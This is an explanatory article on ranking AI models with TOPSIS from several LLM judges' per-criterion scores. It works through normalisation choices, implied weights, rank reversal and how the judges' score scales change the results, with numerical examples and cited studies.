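# Ranking AI models with TOPSIS from several LLM judges' scores: normalisation and rank reversal

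## How TOPSIS turns judges' scores into a ranking

TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, is a method from operations research for ranking options scored on several criteria. It constructs two imaginary options, one with the best score on every criterion and one with the worst, and ranks the real options by how close they are to the best and how far they are from the worst. Planners use it in logistics, manufacturing, marketing and engineering (Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski, 2023, *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*), and researchers now also use it to rank AI models.

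The scores used to rank AI models can come from tests with fixed answers, human raters, or other AI models acting as judges. Judging by AI has spread very quickly. AI judges produce many scores on several criteria, which TOPSIS can combine into a single ranking.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's answers. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes a judge that receives an answer, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, then returns a verdict, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In pointwise scoring, the judge looks at one answer at a time and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison it picks the better of two answers, and in listwise evaluation it orders a whole set. TOPSIS needs numbers, so it uses pointwise scores. A known weakness of these scores is that a judge that gives one answer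 a 5 and another a 4 will not reliably prefer the first when it sees the two side by side.

Evaluators adopted LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, such as those that compare an answer's wording with a reference text, miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 used LLM judges, but in 2025 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers validated their judges against human raters. Where comparisons exist, the judges follow human opinion better on overall quality than on narrow criteria such as fluency. This matters for TOPSIS because it starts from scores on the narrow criteria.

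Evaluators use several criteria because an answer can be correct but unreadable, or fluent but wrong, and a single score doesn't show which. In *MoveBench*, a benchmark for AI fitness coaches, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) grade workout plans on eight dimensions, including medical safety, readability and fit with the user's surroundings. They argue that single metrics such as exact-match accuracy cannot capture the quality of an open-ended response.

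The prompt has to require a separate score for each criterion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, but the prompt has space for only one integer. A judge that follows it merges the three criteria itself, with weights that nobody can inspect, so there are no separate scores for TOPSIS to combine.

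Evaluators use several judges because judges differ, sometimes by more than the models do. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, had three judges grade the same saved answers from 14 models. The most lenient and strictest judges differed by 7.0 percentage points, while two successive versions of Claude Sonnet differed by 1.8 when averaged over the three judges. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.0% of the tasks when it graded its own answers and 73.3% when GPT-5.5 graded them. Opus was also the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, so most of that gap may be general leniency rather than favouritism.

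A uniformly harsh judge lowers every model's score but does not necessarily change their order. Judges that favour particular models are a bigger problem. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, used GPT-5.4 both as a judge and as one of seven candidates, and GPT-5.4 ranked itself first. The study then added two judges from outside the candidate pool. With each judge's own candidate left out, correlations between the three judges' rankings ranged from 0.886 to 0.964, where 1 means an identical order.

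Other evaluations have found less agreement. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, reports that when a single judge scores every model, replacing that judge changes the ranking. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found that rank correlations between LLM judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or lower, and concluded that nobody should rank models with LLM judges. For people who do so anyway, it recommends using several judges and publishing the score on each criterion along with the ranks.

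### The score table

Suppose three models answer 100 test questions, and three judges score every answer on two criteria. This gives 1,800 scores, each labelled by model, criterion, judge and question. TOPSIS starts from a table with one row per model and one column per criterion, so the analyst must first reduce the 1,800 scores to six.

The usual route is to average, first over the test items and then over the judges. If $x_{ijkq}$ is the score that judge $k$ gives to model $i$ on criterion $j$ for item $q$, with $K$ judges and $Q$ items, the entry in the score table is

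$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}x_{ijkq}\right).$$

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) follows this recipe, although its judges grade machine-written test questions and not models' answers. Two judges give each of 200 items an integer from 1 to 5 on every dimension they can assess. The evaluators take each judge's mean, average the two means with equal weight, and multiply by 20 to get a figure on a 100-point scale. (The lowest possible figure is therefore 20.)

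The order of averaging makes no difference when the data are complete, but it does when scores are missing. If one judge fails to return a usable score on a third of the items, pooling all the scores gives that judge less weight. Averaging each judge's scores separately keeps the weights equal, but the judges' averages then cover different items. In MoveBench, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an open-ended item only if all three judges gave it valid scores.

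MoveBench also shows how a benchmark can skip the score table. For each item, it adds up each judge's points across the criteria, then averages the three sums with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The item scores zero if at least two judges flag the answer as unsafe. A model's score for open-ended questions is its total points divided by the points available, so the results on separate criteria are lost. To apply TOPSIS, an evaluator would have to stop before adding all the criteria together and keep a column for each dimension, such as safety or readability. The dimensions would have to apply to every model, because many of the 5,012 criteria belong to a single question and make no sense as columns.

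Averaging discards two things: how much a model's scores vary from item to item, and how much the judges disagree. There are other ways of combining judges, some of which keep part of this information, but the plain average is enough to explain TOPSIS. The rest of the calculation uses this score table, with scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Model | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 |
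| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

A is the most accurate, B is the clearest, and C is no better than either on any criterion. A and B both average 7.5, so a plain average cannot rank one above the other.

### Origins and appeal

Hwang and Yoon introduced TOPSIS in *Multiple Attribute Decision Making* (1981), a survey of methods for choosing between options with several attributes. In *An in-depth review of theory of the TOPSIS method*, Çelikbilek and Tüysüz (2020) report that it has become the second most widely used method of this kind, after the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare criteria and options two at a time. They attribute its popularity to its simplicity and the ease with which it handles many criteria and options. In *An extension of TOPSIS for group decision making*, Shih, Shyur and Lee (2007) list among its advantages a logic that resembles human choice, a single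 number that reflects both the best and the worst case, and a calculation that fits in a spreadsheet.

TOPSIS also suits language model evaluation because the criteria often come in different units. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had human raters mark 11 models' answers as correct or incorrect, and grade them from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, precision and understandability. A share of correct answers and a grade out of ten cannot sensibly be added directly, but TOPSIS includes a step that rescales them.

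Nemati, Assadi Shalmani and colleagues (2025) used TOPSIS to rank models on ten metrics in *Benchmarking Large Language Models from Open and Closed Source Models*. They chose it partly because it gives a "clear, objective, and mathematically grounded ranking". Anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get the same list, but the ranking is less objective than this description suggests because the evaluators chose the metrics and set their weights, at 1 for four of them, 0.9 for two and 0.85 for the other four.

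### The calculation

The steps below follow Hwang and Yoon's algorithm as Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, restate it.

**Normalise.** Divide every score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its column:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is vector normalisation. It removes the units, so a column gives the same result in percentages as in fractions. In the table, the divisor is $\sqrt{81+49+25}=\sqrt{155}\approx 12.45$ for accuracy and $\sqrt{36+64+36}=\sqrt{136}\approx 11.66$ for clarity. A's scores become 0.723 and 0.514, B's 0.562 and 0.686, and C's 0.402 and 0.514. Other normalisations exist, and the choice affects how much each criterion counts.

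TOPSIS **weights** the scores by multiplying each column by its criterion's weight $w_j$, so that $v_{ij}=w_j r_{ij}$. The weights conventionally sum to 1, so two equally important criteria each have a weight of 0.5, which halves every number.

**Find the reference points.** The ideal point takes the highest weighted normalised score in every column, and the anti-ideal point takes the lowest:

$$v_j^{+}=\max_i v_{ij},\qquad v_j^{-}=\min_i v_{ij}.$$

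For a criterion where less is better, such as cost, the ideal point takes the lowest value and the anti-ideal point takes the highest. In the example, the ideal point is (0.361, 0.343), which combines A's accuracy with B's clarity, and no real model has both values. The anti-ideal point is (0.201, 0.257), which is C's position.

**Measure the distances.** Compute each model's Euclidean, or straight-line, distance to both points:

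$$D_i^{+}=\sqrt{\sum_j (v_{ij}-v_j^{+})^2},\qquad D_i^{-}=\sqrt{\sum_j (v_{ij}-v_j^{-})^2}.$$

A matches the ideal point on accuracy and falls 0.086 short on clarity, so its distance to the ideal point is 0.086. Its distance to the anti-ideal point is 0.161, all of it from accuracy. B falls short of the ideal point only on accuracy, so its distance to that point is 0.080. It beats the anti-ideal point by 0.080 on accuracy and 0.086 on clarity, so its straight-line distance to the anti-ideal point is $\sqrt{0.080^2+0.086^2}\approx 0.117$.

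**Compute closeness and sort.** Closeness is the distance to the anti-ideal point as a share of the two distances together:

$$\text{closeness}_i=\frac{D_i^{-}}{D_i^{-}+D_i^{+}}.$$

It runs from 0, for a model that is worst in every column, to 1, for a model that is best in every column. If all the models have identical scores, both distances are zero and closeness has no value. The model with the highest closeness comes first. (Costa and colleagues print the fraction with the distance to the ideal point on top, a slip that would turn the ranking upside down.)

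| Model | Accuracy, weighted | Clarity, weighted | Distance to ideal | Distance to anti-ideal | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.361 | 0.257 | 0.086 | 0.161 | 0.652 |
| B | 0.281 | 0.343 | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.594 |
| C | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |

The order is A, B, C. No model is both nearest to the ideal point and farthest from the anti-ideal point, which is how people often describe the option TOPSIS chooses. B is slightly nearer to the ideal, while A is much farther from the anti-ideal. The closeness formula treats the two distances as equally important, so A ranks first. Çelikbilek and Tüysüz list this equal weighting among the standing criticisms of the method, since an evaluator who cares more about avoiding bad models than finding excellent ones cannot express that preference in the formula.

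C affects the calculation even though it had no chance of ranking first. It contributes to both divisors, and it sets the anti-ideal point on accuracy. A's whole advantage comes from its distance from that point. Because each model's result depends on the other models in the table, the ranking can change when an evaluator adds or removes one.

### Two models

With only two models in the table the calculation collapses into something much simpler. Call them P and Q. In every column one of them holds the higher score and thereby sets the ideal point, and the other holds the lower score and sets the anti-ideal point. (If they tie, the column adds nothing to any distance.)

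Take a column where P is ahead. P coincides with the ideal point there, so the column adds nothing to P's distance to the ideal point, and it adds the full gap between the models to P's distance to the anti-ideal point. In a column where Q is ahead the reverse holds: P coincides with the anti-ideal point and falls short of the ideal point by the full gap. P's distance to the anti-ideal point therefore collects exactly the columns that P wins, and its distance to the ideal point collects exactly the columns that Q wins. Define P's lead as the combined length of the gaps in its favour,

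$$L_P=\sqrt{\sum_{j:\,P\text{ ahead}}(v_{Pj}-v_{Qj})^2},$$

and define $L_Q$ in the same way over the columns where Q is ahead. Then $D_P^{-}=L_P$ and $D_P^{+}=L_Q$, while for Q the two distances trade places. Closeness becomes

$$\text{closeness}_P=\frac{L_P}{L_P+L_Q},\qquad \text{closeness}_Q=\frac{L_Q}{L_P+L_Q}.$$

Each model's closeness is its lead divided by the sum of both leads. If P's lead is 0.06 and Q's is 0.09, closeness is 0.4 for P and 0.6 for Q. The two values always add up to 1, which is not true of larger tables. The model with the larger lead always ranks first.

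What counts as a long lead depends on the earlier steps, because the gaps are gaps between normalised and weighted scores. Suppose there are two criteria, P is ahead on the first and Q on the second. With vector normalisation, P ranks first exactly when

$$w_1\,\frac{s_{P1}-s_{Q1}}{\sqrt{s_{P1}^2+s_{Q1}^2}}\;>\;w_2\,\frac{s_{Q2}-s_{P2}}{\sqrt{s_{P2}^2+s_{Q2}^2}}.$$

A two-point lead thus counts for more in a column of low scores than in a column of high ones. The formula with $L_P$ and $L_Q$ also holds for other ways of rescaling a column, as long as the rescaling keeps the two models in the same order and the reference points come from those two models. It fails if the evaluator fixes the reference points in advance, such as at the ends of the judges' scale.

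### What closeness does not measure

Closeness depends on which other models are in the table, so it doesn't measure absolute quality. A closeness of 0.652 is not a grade of 65%. C has middling scores, 5 and 6 out of 10, but its closeness is 0 because two better models are in the same table. If the table held only B and C, B's closeness would rise from 0.594 to 1, because no judge scores C above B.

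Vector normalisation hides even a large drop in quality if every model's score falls by the same proportion. If all the accuracy scores in the example are halved, to 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, the divisor halves too, so the normalised scores and closeness values don't change. For the same reason, closeness values from different tables can't be compared directly.

Closeness also differs from a weighted average. In the worked example, TOPSIS ranks A first, but adding up the same weighted normalised scores puts B narrowly ahead, with 0.624 to A's 0.619.

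A picture helps to explain the difference. Draw a straight line from the anti-ideal point to the ideal point. Every model has a position along that line and a distance off it. When all the criteria have the same range, which one can rescale to run from 0 at the anti-ideal point to 1 at the ideal point, the position is simply the mean $M$ of the model's rescaled scores, and the distance off the line corresponds to their standard deviation $S$, a measure of how uneven they are. Susmaga and colleagues show that, for $n$ equally weighted criteria,

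$$\frac{D^{-}}{\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{M^2+S^2},\qquad \frac{D^{+}}{\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{(1-M)^2+S^2}.$$

A weighted average would use only $M$, but TOPSIS also uses $S$. Unevenness adds $S^2$ under both square roots, which brings the two distances closer to equality and pulls closeness towards one half. Szczęch and Susmaga (2025), in *Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS*, explain that unevenness therefore lowers the closeness of a model in the upper half of the range, raises it for a model in the lower half, and has no effect on a model exactly in the middle. They add that decision makers cannot control this effect in standard TOPSIS. There is no obvious reason for an evaluator to want the effect to reverse at the midpoint.

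In the example, the accuracy column has nearly twice the range of the clarity column after normalisation, so a model's position along the line depends more on accuracy than on clarity. A has the highest accuracy and is 78% of the way along, while B is 61% of the way. A also has the lowest clarity, and its uneven scores put it about twice as far off the line as B. Distance from the line lowers A's closeness from 0.778 to 0.652 and B's from 0.611 to 0.594, so A still ranks ahead of B.

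Çelikbilek and Tüysüz measured how often TOPSIS ranks differently from an average. They simulated 1,000 classes of 20 students, with random grades in 10 courses and random course credits, and compared several ranking methods with the ordinary credit-weighted grade average. TOPSIS put every student within one place of their grade-average rank in only 11.5% of the runs, compared with 31.9% for the Analytic Hierarchy Process and 38.8% for another method, MOORA. Random grades in ten independent courses leave many students with nearly equal averages, so small differences between methods change many students' places. Even the Analytic Hierarchy Process reproduced the full order exactly in only 0.7% of the runs.

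Çelikbilek and Tüysüz treat these departures as errors, which is fair only if the grade average is the right answer. Anyone who believes that can simply compute the average. The evaluators of the student-policy chatbot did something similar, scoring groundedness and correctness and reporting the mean. The simulation does show that TOPSIS is not a harmless way to present what the average would have shown.

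### Dominance

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. In the example, A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other. Any sensible ranking should place a dominating model above the one it dominates, and TOPSIS always does. This is worth proving in full, because so much else about a TOPSIS ranking depends on which other models are in the comparison.

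Let P dominate Q, in a table that may contain any number of other models, and let every weight be positive. Normalising and weighting a column multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, so P's weighted normalised score is still at least as high as Q's in every column and higher in at least one. In each column the ideal point is at least as high as both models, and the anti-ideal point at least as low:

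$$v_j^{-}\;\le\; v_{Qj}\;\le\; v_{Pj}\;\le\; v_j^{+}.$$

P's shortfall from the ideal point is therefore never larger than Q's in any column, and it is smaller where P is strictly ahead. Shortfalls are non-negative, so squaring and adding them preserves this order, which gives $D_P^{+}<D_Q^{+}$. By the same argument, P's margin over the anti-ideal point is never smaller than Q's and is larger in at least one column, so $D_P^{-}>D_Q^{-}$. Closeness rises with the distance to the anti-ideal point and falls with the distance to the ideal point, so P's closeness is strictly higher than Q's.

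The other models affect the argument only by setting the two reference points. The argument holds wherever those points lie, provided no model scores above the ideal point or below the anti-ideal point, so adding a model cannot move C above A or B. The proof also requires a distance calculated from a sum with one term per column, as ordinary Euclidean distance is.

Çelikbilek and Tüysüz describe a paradox of TOPSIS in which an option moves away from the anti-ideal point without moving towards the ideal point, and so overtakes better options. Their objection applies only when the option gets worse on one criterion while improving on another. An option that improves on some criteria and gets worse on none moves towards the ideal point and away from the anti-ideal point at the same time, unless it already had the best score on the criteria where it improves.

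The share of model pairs that dominance covers shrinks quickly as criteria are added. If scores on different criteria were independent and free of ties, one model would dominate the other in half of all pairs with two criteria, but in only one pair in 512 with ten, the number that Nemati and colleagues used. Scores on real criteria tend to rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common than that. In pairs where neither model dominates, such as A and B, each model leads on at least one criterion, and the order depends on how TOPSIS scales those leads against each other.

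## What normalisation does to the weight of each criterion

A criterion's influence on the ranking depends on its weight and on how far apart the models' scores on it are after normalisation. Accuracy and clarity therefore usually influence the ranking unequally, even if an evaluator gives each a weight of 0.5.

### Implied weights

TOPSIS uses only the differences within each column. Adding a constant to a normalised column moves the ideal and anti-ideal points by the same amount as the models, so no distance changes. Doubling every number in a normalised column has the same effect as doubling the criterion's weight. A criterion's influence on the ranking therefore depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its normalised scores.

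With vector normalisation, this spread follows from the mean and standard deviation of the original scores. Take a column with $m$ models, mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The sum of its squared scores is $m(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2)$. Vector normalisation divides every score by the square root of that sum, so it divides the standard deviation by the same number:

$$\sigma(r_j)=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sqrt{m(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{c_j}{\sqrt{1+c_j^2}}\approx\frac{c_j}{\sqrt m},\qquad c_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}.$$

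The ratio $c_j$ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. When $c_j$ is 0.3, the approximation is about 4% too high, and the error shrinks as $c_j$ falls. The factor $\sqrt m$ is the same for every column, so it cancels when comparing criteria within a table. Multiplying each stated weight by its column's normalised spread, then rescaling the products to add up to 1, gives a set of implied weights.

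In the worked example, accuracy has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so its coefficient of variation is 0.233. The coefficient for the clarity criterion is 0.141. The stated weights are equal, but the implied weights are about 0.62 for accuracy and 0.38 for clarity. The implied weights indicate each criterion's influence but don't determine the ranking by themselves, because TOPSIS squares the gaps and measures them from the best and worst scores.

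Mukhametzyanov, in *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization of Multidimensional Data*, calls this kind of imbalance a "hidden priority", since one criterion counts for more than another before anyone assigns weights. He attributes it both to unequal ranges and to normalised values being generally higher in some columns than in others, but only the unequal ranges matter in TOPSIS.

### Compressed scores

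Suppose judges score ten models on safety and accuracy. On safety, five models get 8 and five get 9. On accuracy, five get 4 and five get 8. The coefficients of variation are 0.059 for safety and 0.333 for accuracy. With equal stated weights, the implied weight of safety is only 0.16. Because the distances use squared gaps, the safety gap adds only one twenty-ninth as much to a squared distance as the accuracy gap. The evaluator would have to give safety a stated weight of about 0.84 to make the two weighted spreads equal.

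LLM judges often compress their scores in this way. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes scores that cluster around the middle of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini judged answers on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. For the same spread, vector normalisation gives more influence to criteria on which the judges give lower scores. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives a coefficient of variation of 0.1 around a mean of 5, but only 0.056 around a mean of 9.

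Scores on a criterion may fall in a narrow range because the models really are about equally good on it, or because the judges fail to detect or express the differences between them. In the first case, the criterion has little to contribute to the ranking. The score table can look identical in both cases, so no normalisation can distinguish them. Bang and colleagues similarly note that normalising the scores cannot restore variance that was never in the data. Their method, UniScore, uses an outside signal, such as user votes, to split texts into a high and a low group. It then measures how differently the judge scores the two groups on each criterion and gives more weight to criteria that separate them well. An evaluator ranking AI models would need a comparable signal, such as human preferences.

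Some evaluators also calculate the weights from the scores. Entropy weighting, reviewed in *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* (2026), gives a criterion more weight the more unevenly its scores are distributed. Combining it with vector normalisation counts spread twice. In the ten-model example, entropy weighting gives accuracy about 33 times the weight of safety, and vector normalisation multiplies that ratio by another 5.4. The review warns that a criterion with little variation may still be essential, and safety could easily be such a criterion.

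### Five normalisations of one table

Vector normalisation is the default in TOPSIS, but there are many alternatives. Four common ones are:

$$\text{max: }\frac{s_{ij}}{\max_i s_{ij}}\qquad \text{sum: }\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_i s_{ij}}\qquad \text{min-max: }\frac{s_{ij}-\min_i s_{ij}}{\max_i s_{ij}-\min_i s_{ij}}\qquad \text{z-score: }\frac{s_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Max normalisation divides each score by the highest score in the column, and sum normalisation divides it by the column total. Min-max normalisation sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. The z-score is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the column mean. The table below applies all five methods to the scores of A (9, 6), B (7, 8) and C (5, 6), with equal weights. C's closeness is 0 under every method.

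| Normalisation | Closeness of A | Closeness of B | First | One accuracy point is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 0.652 | 0.594 | A | 0.94 clarity points |
| Max | 0.640 | 0.601 | A | 0.89 clarity points |
| Sum | 0.656 | 0.592 | A | 0.95 clarity points |
| Min-max | 0.500 | 0.691 | B | 0.50 clarity points |
| Z-score | 0.536 | 0.667 | B | 0.58 clarity points |

The last column explains the change of winner. Let one accuracy point be worth $t$ clarity points. Measured in clarity points, A is 2 from the ideal point and $4t$ from the anti-ideal point, while B is $2t$ from the ideal point and $\sqrt{4t^2+4}$ from the anti-ideal point. A has the higher closeness when

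$$2t^2>\sqrt{t^2+1},$$

which holds when $t$ is above about 0.80. Vector, max and sum normalisation divide each column by a measure of its overall size. The accuracy and clarity scores are of similar size, so a point remains worth nearly the same in both columns. Min-max and z-score normalisation divide by a measure of spread. Accuracy has a range of 4 points and clarity a range of 2, so min-max makes an accuracy point worth half a clarity point.

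The choice of normalisation has about the same effect as a substantial change in the weights. With vector normalisation, A stays first until the weight of accuracy falls below 0.46, but with min-max the evaluator would have to raise that weight above 0.62 to put A first.

Min-max normalisation gives every column the same range, so a criterion's weight reflects the importance of the full gap between the worst and best models in the table on that criterion. This keeps a criterion with closely spaced scores from losing its influence, but it also magnifies noise. Suppose the clarity scores were 7.9, 8.0 and 7.9 instead of 6, 8 and 6. If each figure is the average of 300 scores, a one-point change in 30 of them accounts for the whole difference. Min-max still turns the column into 0, 1 and 0, so B still wins by 0.691 to 0.500. With vector normalisation, the column has almost no effect, and A wins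 by 0.978 to 0.500.

Z-scores give every column the same standard deviation, so the implied weights equal the stated ones. Like min-max normalisation, they magnify noise, but they measure the spread from all the scores rather than only the two extremes. Mukhametzyanov argues that researchers have largely overlooked z-score normalisation. If every model has the same score on a criterion, both methods would divide by zero, so the evaluator has to leave the column out.

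With only two models, min-max and z-score normalisation both discard the size of every lead. Min-max turns the two scores on each criterion into 0 and 1, and z-scores turn them into −1 and +1. With equal weights, a model that is ahead by 0.1 points on two criteria and behind by 5 points on a third therefore ranks first, with a closeness of 0.586.

### The zero of the scale

Vector, max and sum normalisation also depend on where the scale starts. Suppose judges use a scale from 1 to 10 and score model A 9 for accuracy and 3.8 for clarity, and model B 7 and 4.8. With only two models, each model's closeness is its normalised lead on the criterion it wins, divided by the sum of both leads. Under vector normalisation, A's lead on accuracy is $2/\sqrt{9^2+7^2}=0.175$ and B's lead on clarity is $1/\sqrt{3.8^2+4.8^2}=0.163$, so A ranks first with a closeness of 0.518.

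Now the evaluator relabels the scale to run from 0 to 9 by subtracting 1 from every score. A has 8 and 2.8, and B has 6 and 3.8. The gaps between the models are the same, but A's normalised lead on the first criterion is now $2/\sqrt{8^2+6^2}=0.200$ and B's on the second is $1/\sqrt{2.8^2+3.8^2}=0.212$. B ranks first with a closeness of 0.514, even though the judges' assessments of the answers have not changed.

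Subtracting 1 from every score lowers both means but not the standard deviations, so both coefficients of variation rise. The effect is larger for clarity, where the mean falls from 4.3 to 3.3, than for accuracy, where it falls from 8 to 7. Dividing by the size of a column makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as cost or response time, where 8 is twice as much as 4. The number given to the lowest grade on a judge's scale is arbitrary, so a score of 8 doesn't mean twice the clarity of a score of 4.

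*Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* compares how vector, max, sum and min-max normalisation respond to changes in a column's scale. All four give the same result when the column is multiplied by a positive number, but only min-max gives the same result when a constant is added. The z-score is also unaffected by either change, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* multiplies its scores from 1 to 5 by 20, which would not affect a TOPSIS ranking. Mapping 1 to 0 and 5 to 100 would also subtract a constant, so it could change the ranking under vector, max or sum normalisation.

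Reversing the direction of a criterion can have a much larger effect. Suppose judges rate ten models for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and give five models a 1 and five a 2. TOPSIS can use these scores directly, as a criterion where less is better. An evaluator who wants higher scores to be better could instead subtract each score from 11 and call the criterion harmlessness, which gives five scores of 10 and five of 9. The coefficient of variation falls from 0.333 to 0.053, and under vector normalisation the criterion loses about five sixths of its influence. Under min-max or z-score normalisation, the criterion has the same influence in both versions.

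### What the simulation studies measured

Several studies nevertheless recommend vector normalisation for TOPSIS. Chakraborty and Yeh (2009), in *A simulation comparison of normalization procedures for TOPSIS*, generated random tables ranging from 4 options and 4 criteria to 20 of each, with 10,000 for each size. The lowest possible value in a column was 1, and the highest was between 10 and 10,000. They ran TOPSIS on each table with vector, max, sum and min-max normalisation and equal weights. Each normalisation scored a third of a point for every other one that produced the same ranking. Vector normalisation had the highest average score at every table size, and min-max had the lowest.

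This index measures agreement between methods, so it favours methods that resemble one another. Vector, max and sum normalisation all divide by the size of the column, while min-max divides by the column's spread. In the example with A, B and C, vector, max and sum would each score two thirds of a point and min-max would score zero, whichever of A and B was the better model. The simulation had no correct ranking to compare the results with.

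Chakraborty and Yeh also tested compressed data. Using eight options and eight criteria, they raised the lower limit of each column in steps, up to 90% of the way to its upper limit. Vector normalisation performed best at every step, and the index for min-max hardly changed. But they compressed all eight columns together, which leaves the balance between criteria roughly as it was. The difficulty with judge scores arises when one criterion is compressed and another is not. Relative spread also differed little between columns in the uncompressed tables. If the random values were uniform, the coefficient of variation would be 0.47 for a column running from 1 to 10 and 0.58 for one from 1 to 10,000.

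Their third test raised one weight at a time by 0.0001 until the ranking changed. Overall, the ranking was least sensitive to the weights under vector normalisation and most sensitive under min-max. An evaluator who is unsure about the weights may welcome a stable ranking, but stability can also result from compression. If a criterion has almost no spread after normalisation, its weight can rise a long way before the ranking changes.

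*Comparative Analysis of Normalization Procedures in TOPSIS Method* (Çelen, 2014) compared the same four normalisations on real data, ranking 13 Turkish banks by 29 financial ratios. Çelen took the weights from three experts, added up the weighted ratios within each of six groups, and calculated the TOPSIS distances from the six totals. The ranking from vector normalisation had a correlation of 0.90 with the min-max ranking, 0.80 with the max ranking and −0.21 with the sum ranking. Türkiye İş Bankası came fourth with vector normalisation and twelfth with sum. Çelen concluded that vector normalisation was the most consistent and that min-max and max were possible alternatives.

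Both studies favour vector normalisation, but they disagree about min-max and sum normalisation. Min-max was the outlier in the simulation but nearly matched vector normalisation on the banks. Sum normalisation nearly matched it in the simulation and was the outlier on the banks. One possible reason is that some financial ratios can be negative. If the positive and negative values in a column nearly cancel, dividing by their sum produces very large values. That cannot happen with scores from 1 to 10, so sum normalisation's poor result on the banks may have little bearing on judge scores.

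Chen (2019) compared vector, sum and min-max normalisation in TOPSIS with entropy weights, and also suggested vector normalisation for the TOPSIS step. Mukhametzyanov objects to choosing a method because it agrees with other methods: "Consistency does not mean truth." He recommends running several sound normalisations and, if the rankings differ, telling the decision maker that the problem is sensitive to the choice of normalisation.

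None of these studies fits LLM judges well, because they deal with criteria in different units, such as euros, percentages and years, which the evaluator has to make comparable. Judge scores usually share a scale with known limits, so an evaluator can rescale them using those limits instead of the observed scores (fixed-bound normalisation).

### How the scale changes the judge

Recoding changes the arithmetic after the judges have finished, but asking for scores on a different scale can also change how the judges behave. Kim and colleagues found this when they changed only the permitted range of scores and kept the answers, criteria and prompt wording fixed. They tested 13 ranges, including familiar ones, such as 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and odd ones, such as 0.74 to 1.48. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and judged them, giving each a single score covering correctness,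 completeness and quality.

The study converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100, using the limits of the range in the prompt:

$$S_{\text{norm}}=100\times\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}.$$

The judge's converted scores varied with the scale, though they would have been identical apart from rounding if it had expressed the same opinion on every scale. Compared with the scale from 0 to 5, 14.2% of the converted scores on the other 12 scales differed by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Large gaps between possible scores may explain some of these differences on the narrowest scales. On the scale from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, adjacent scores with one decimal place are 25 points apart after conversion.

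Some of the largest shifts occur because the judge gives certain numbers more often than others. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It apparently used this round number as a near-perfect score, but 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On this scale, 81.5% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the scale from 0 to 100. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer reduced the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the scale from 0 to 5. The share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests.

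Few evaluators would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. Between the familiar 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 scales, 4.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points on MATH-500, and 20.0% did on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Across all the scales, the average share was 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers and 19.9% for tasks that required more judgement. If the same pattern holds for separate criteria, a change of scale could move clarity scores more than accuracy scores and so alter their implied weights.

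Judges also differed greatly. Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges on science and mathematics questions, using scales from 0 to 5 and from 0.74 to 1.48. For Qwen3.7-Plus, 5.3% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

When GPT-5-mini judged eight models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard using six of the scales, these shifts did not change the order of the models on either benchmark. A TOPSIS ranking could still change, because it also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. On Arena-Hard, the coefficient of variation across the eight models was 0.253 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.257 from 0 to 10 and 0.241 from 0 to 100. Switching between these three scales would change the column's normalised spread by only a few per cent. On the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the coefficient was 0.323, which would increase the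 spread by about a quarter.

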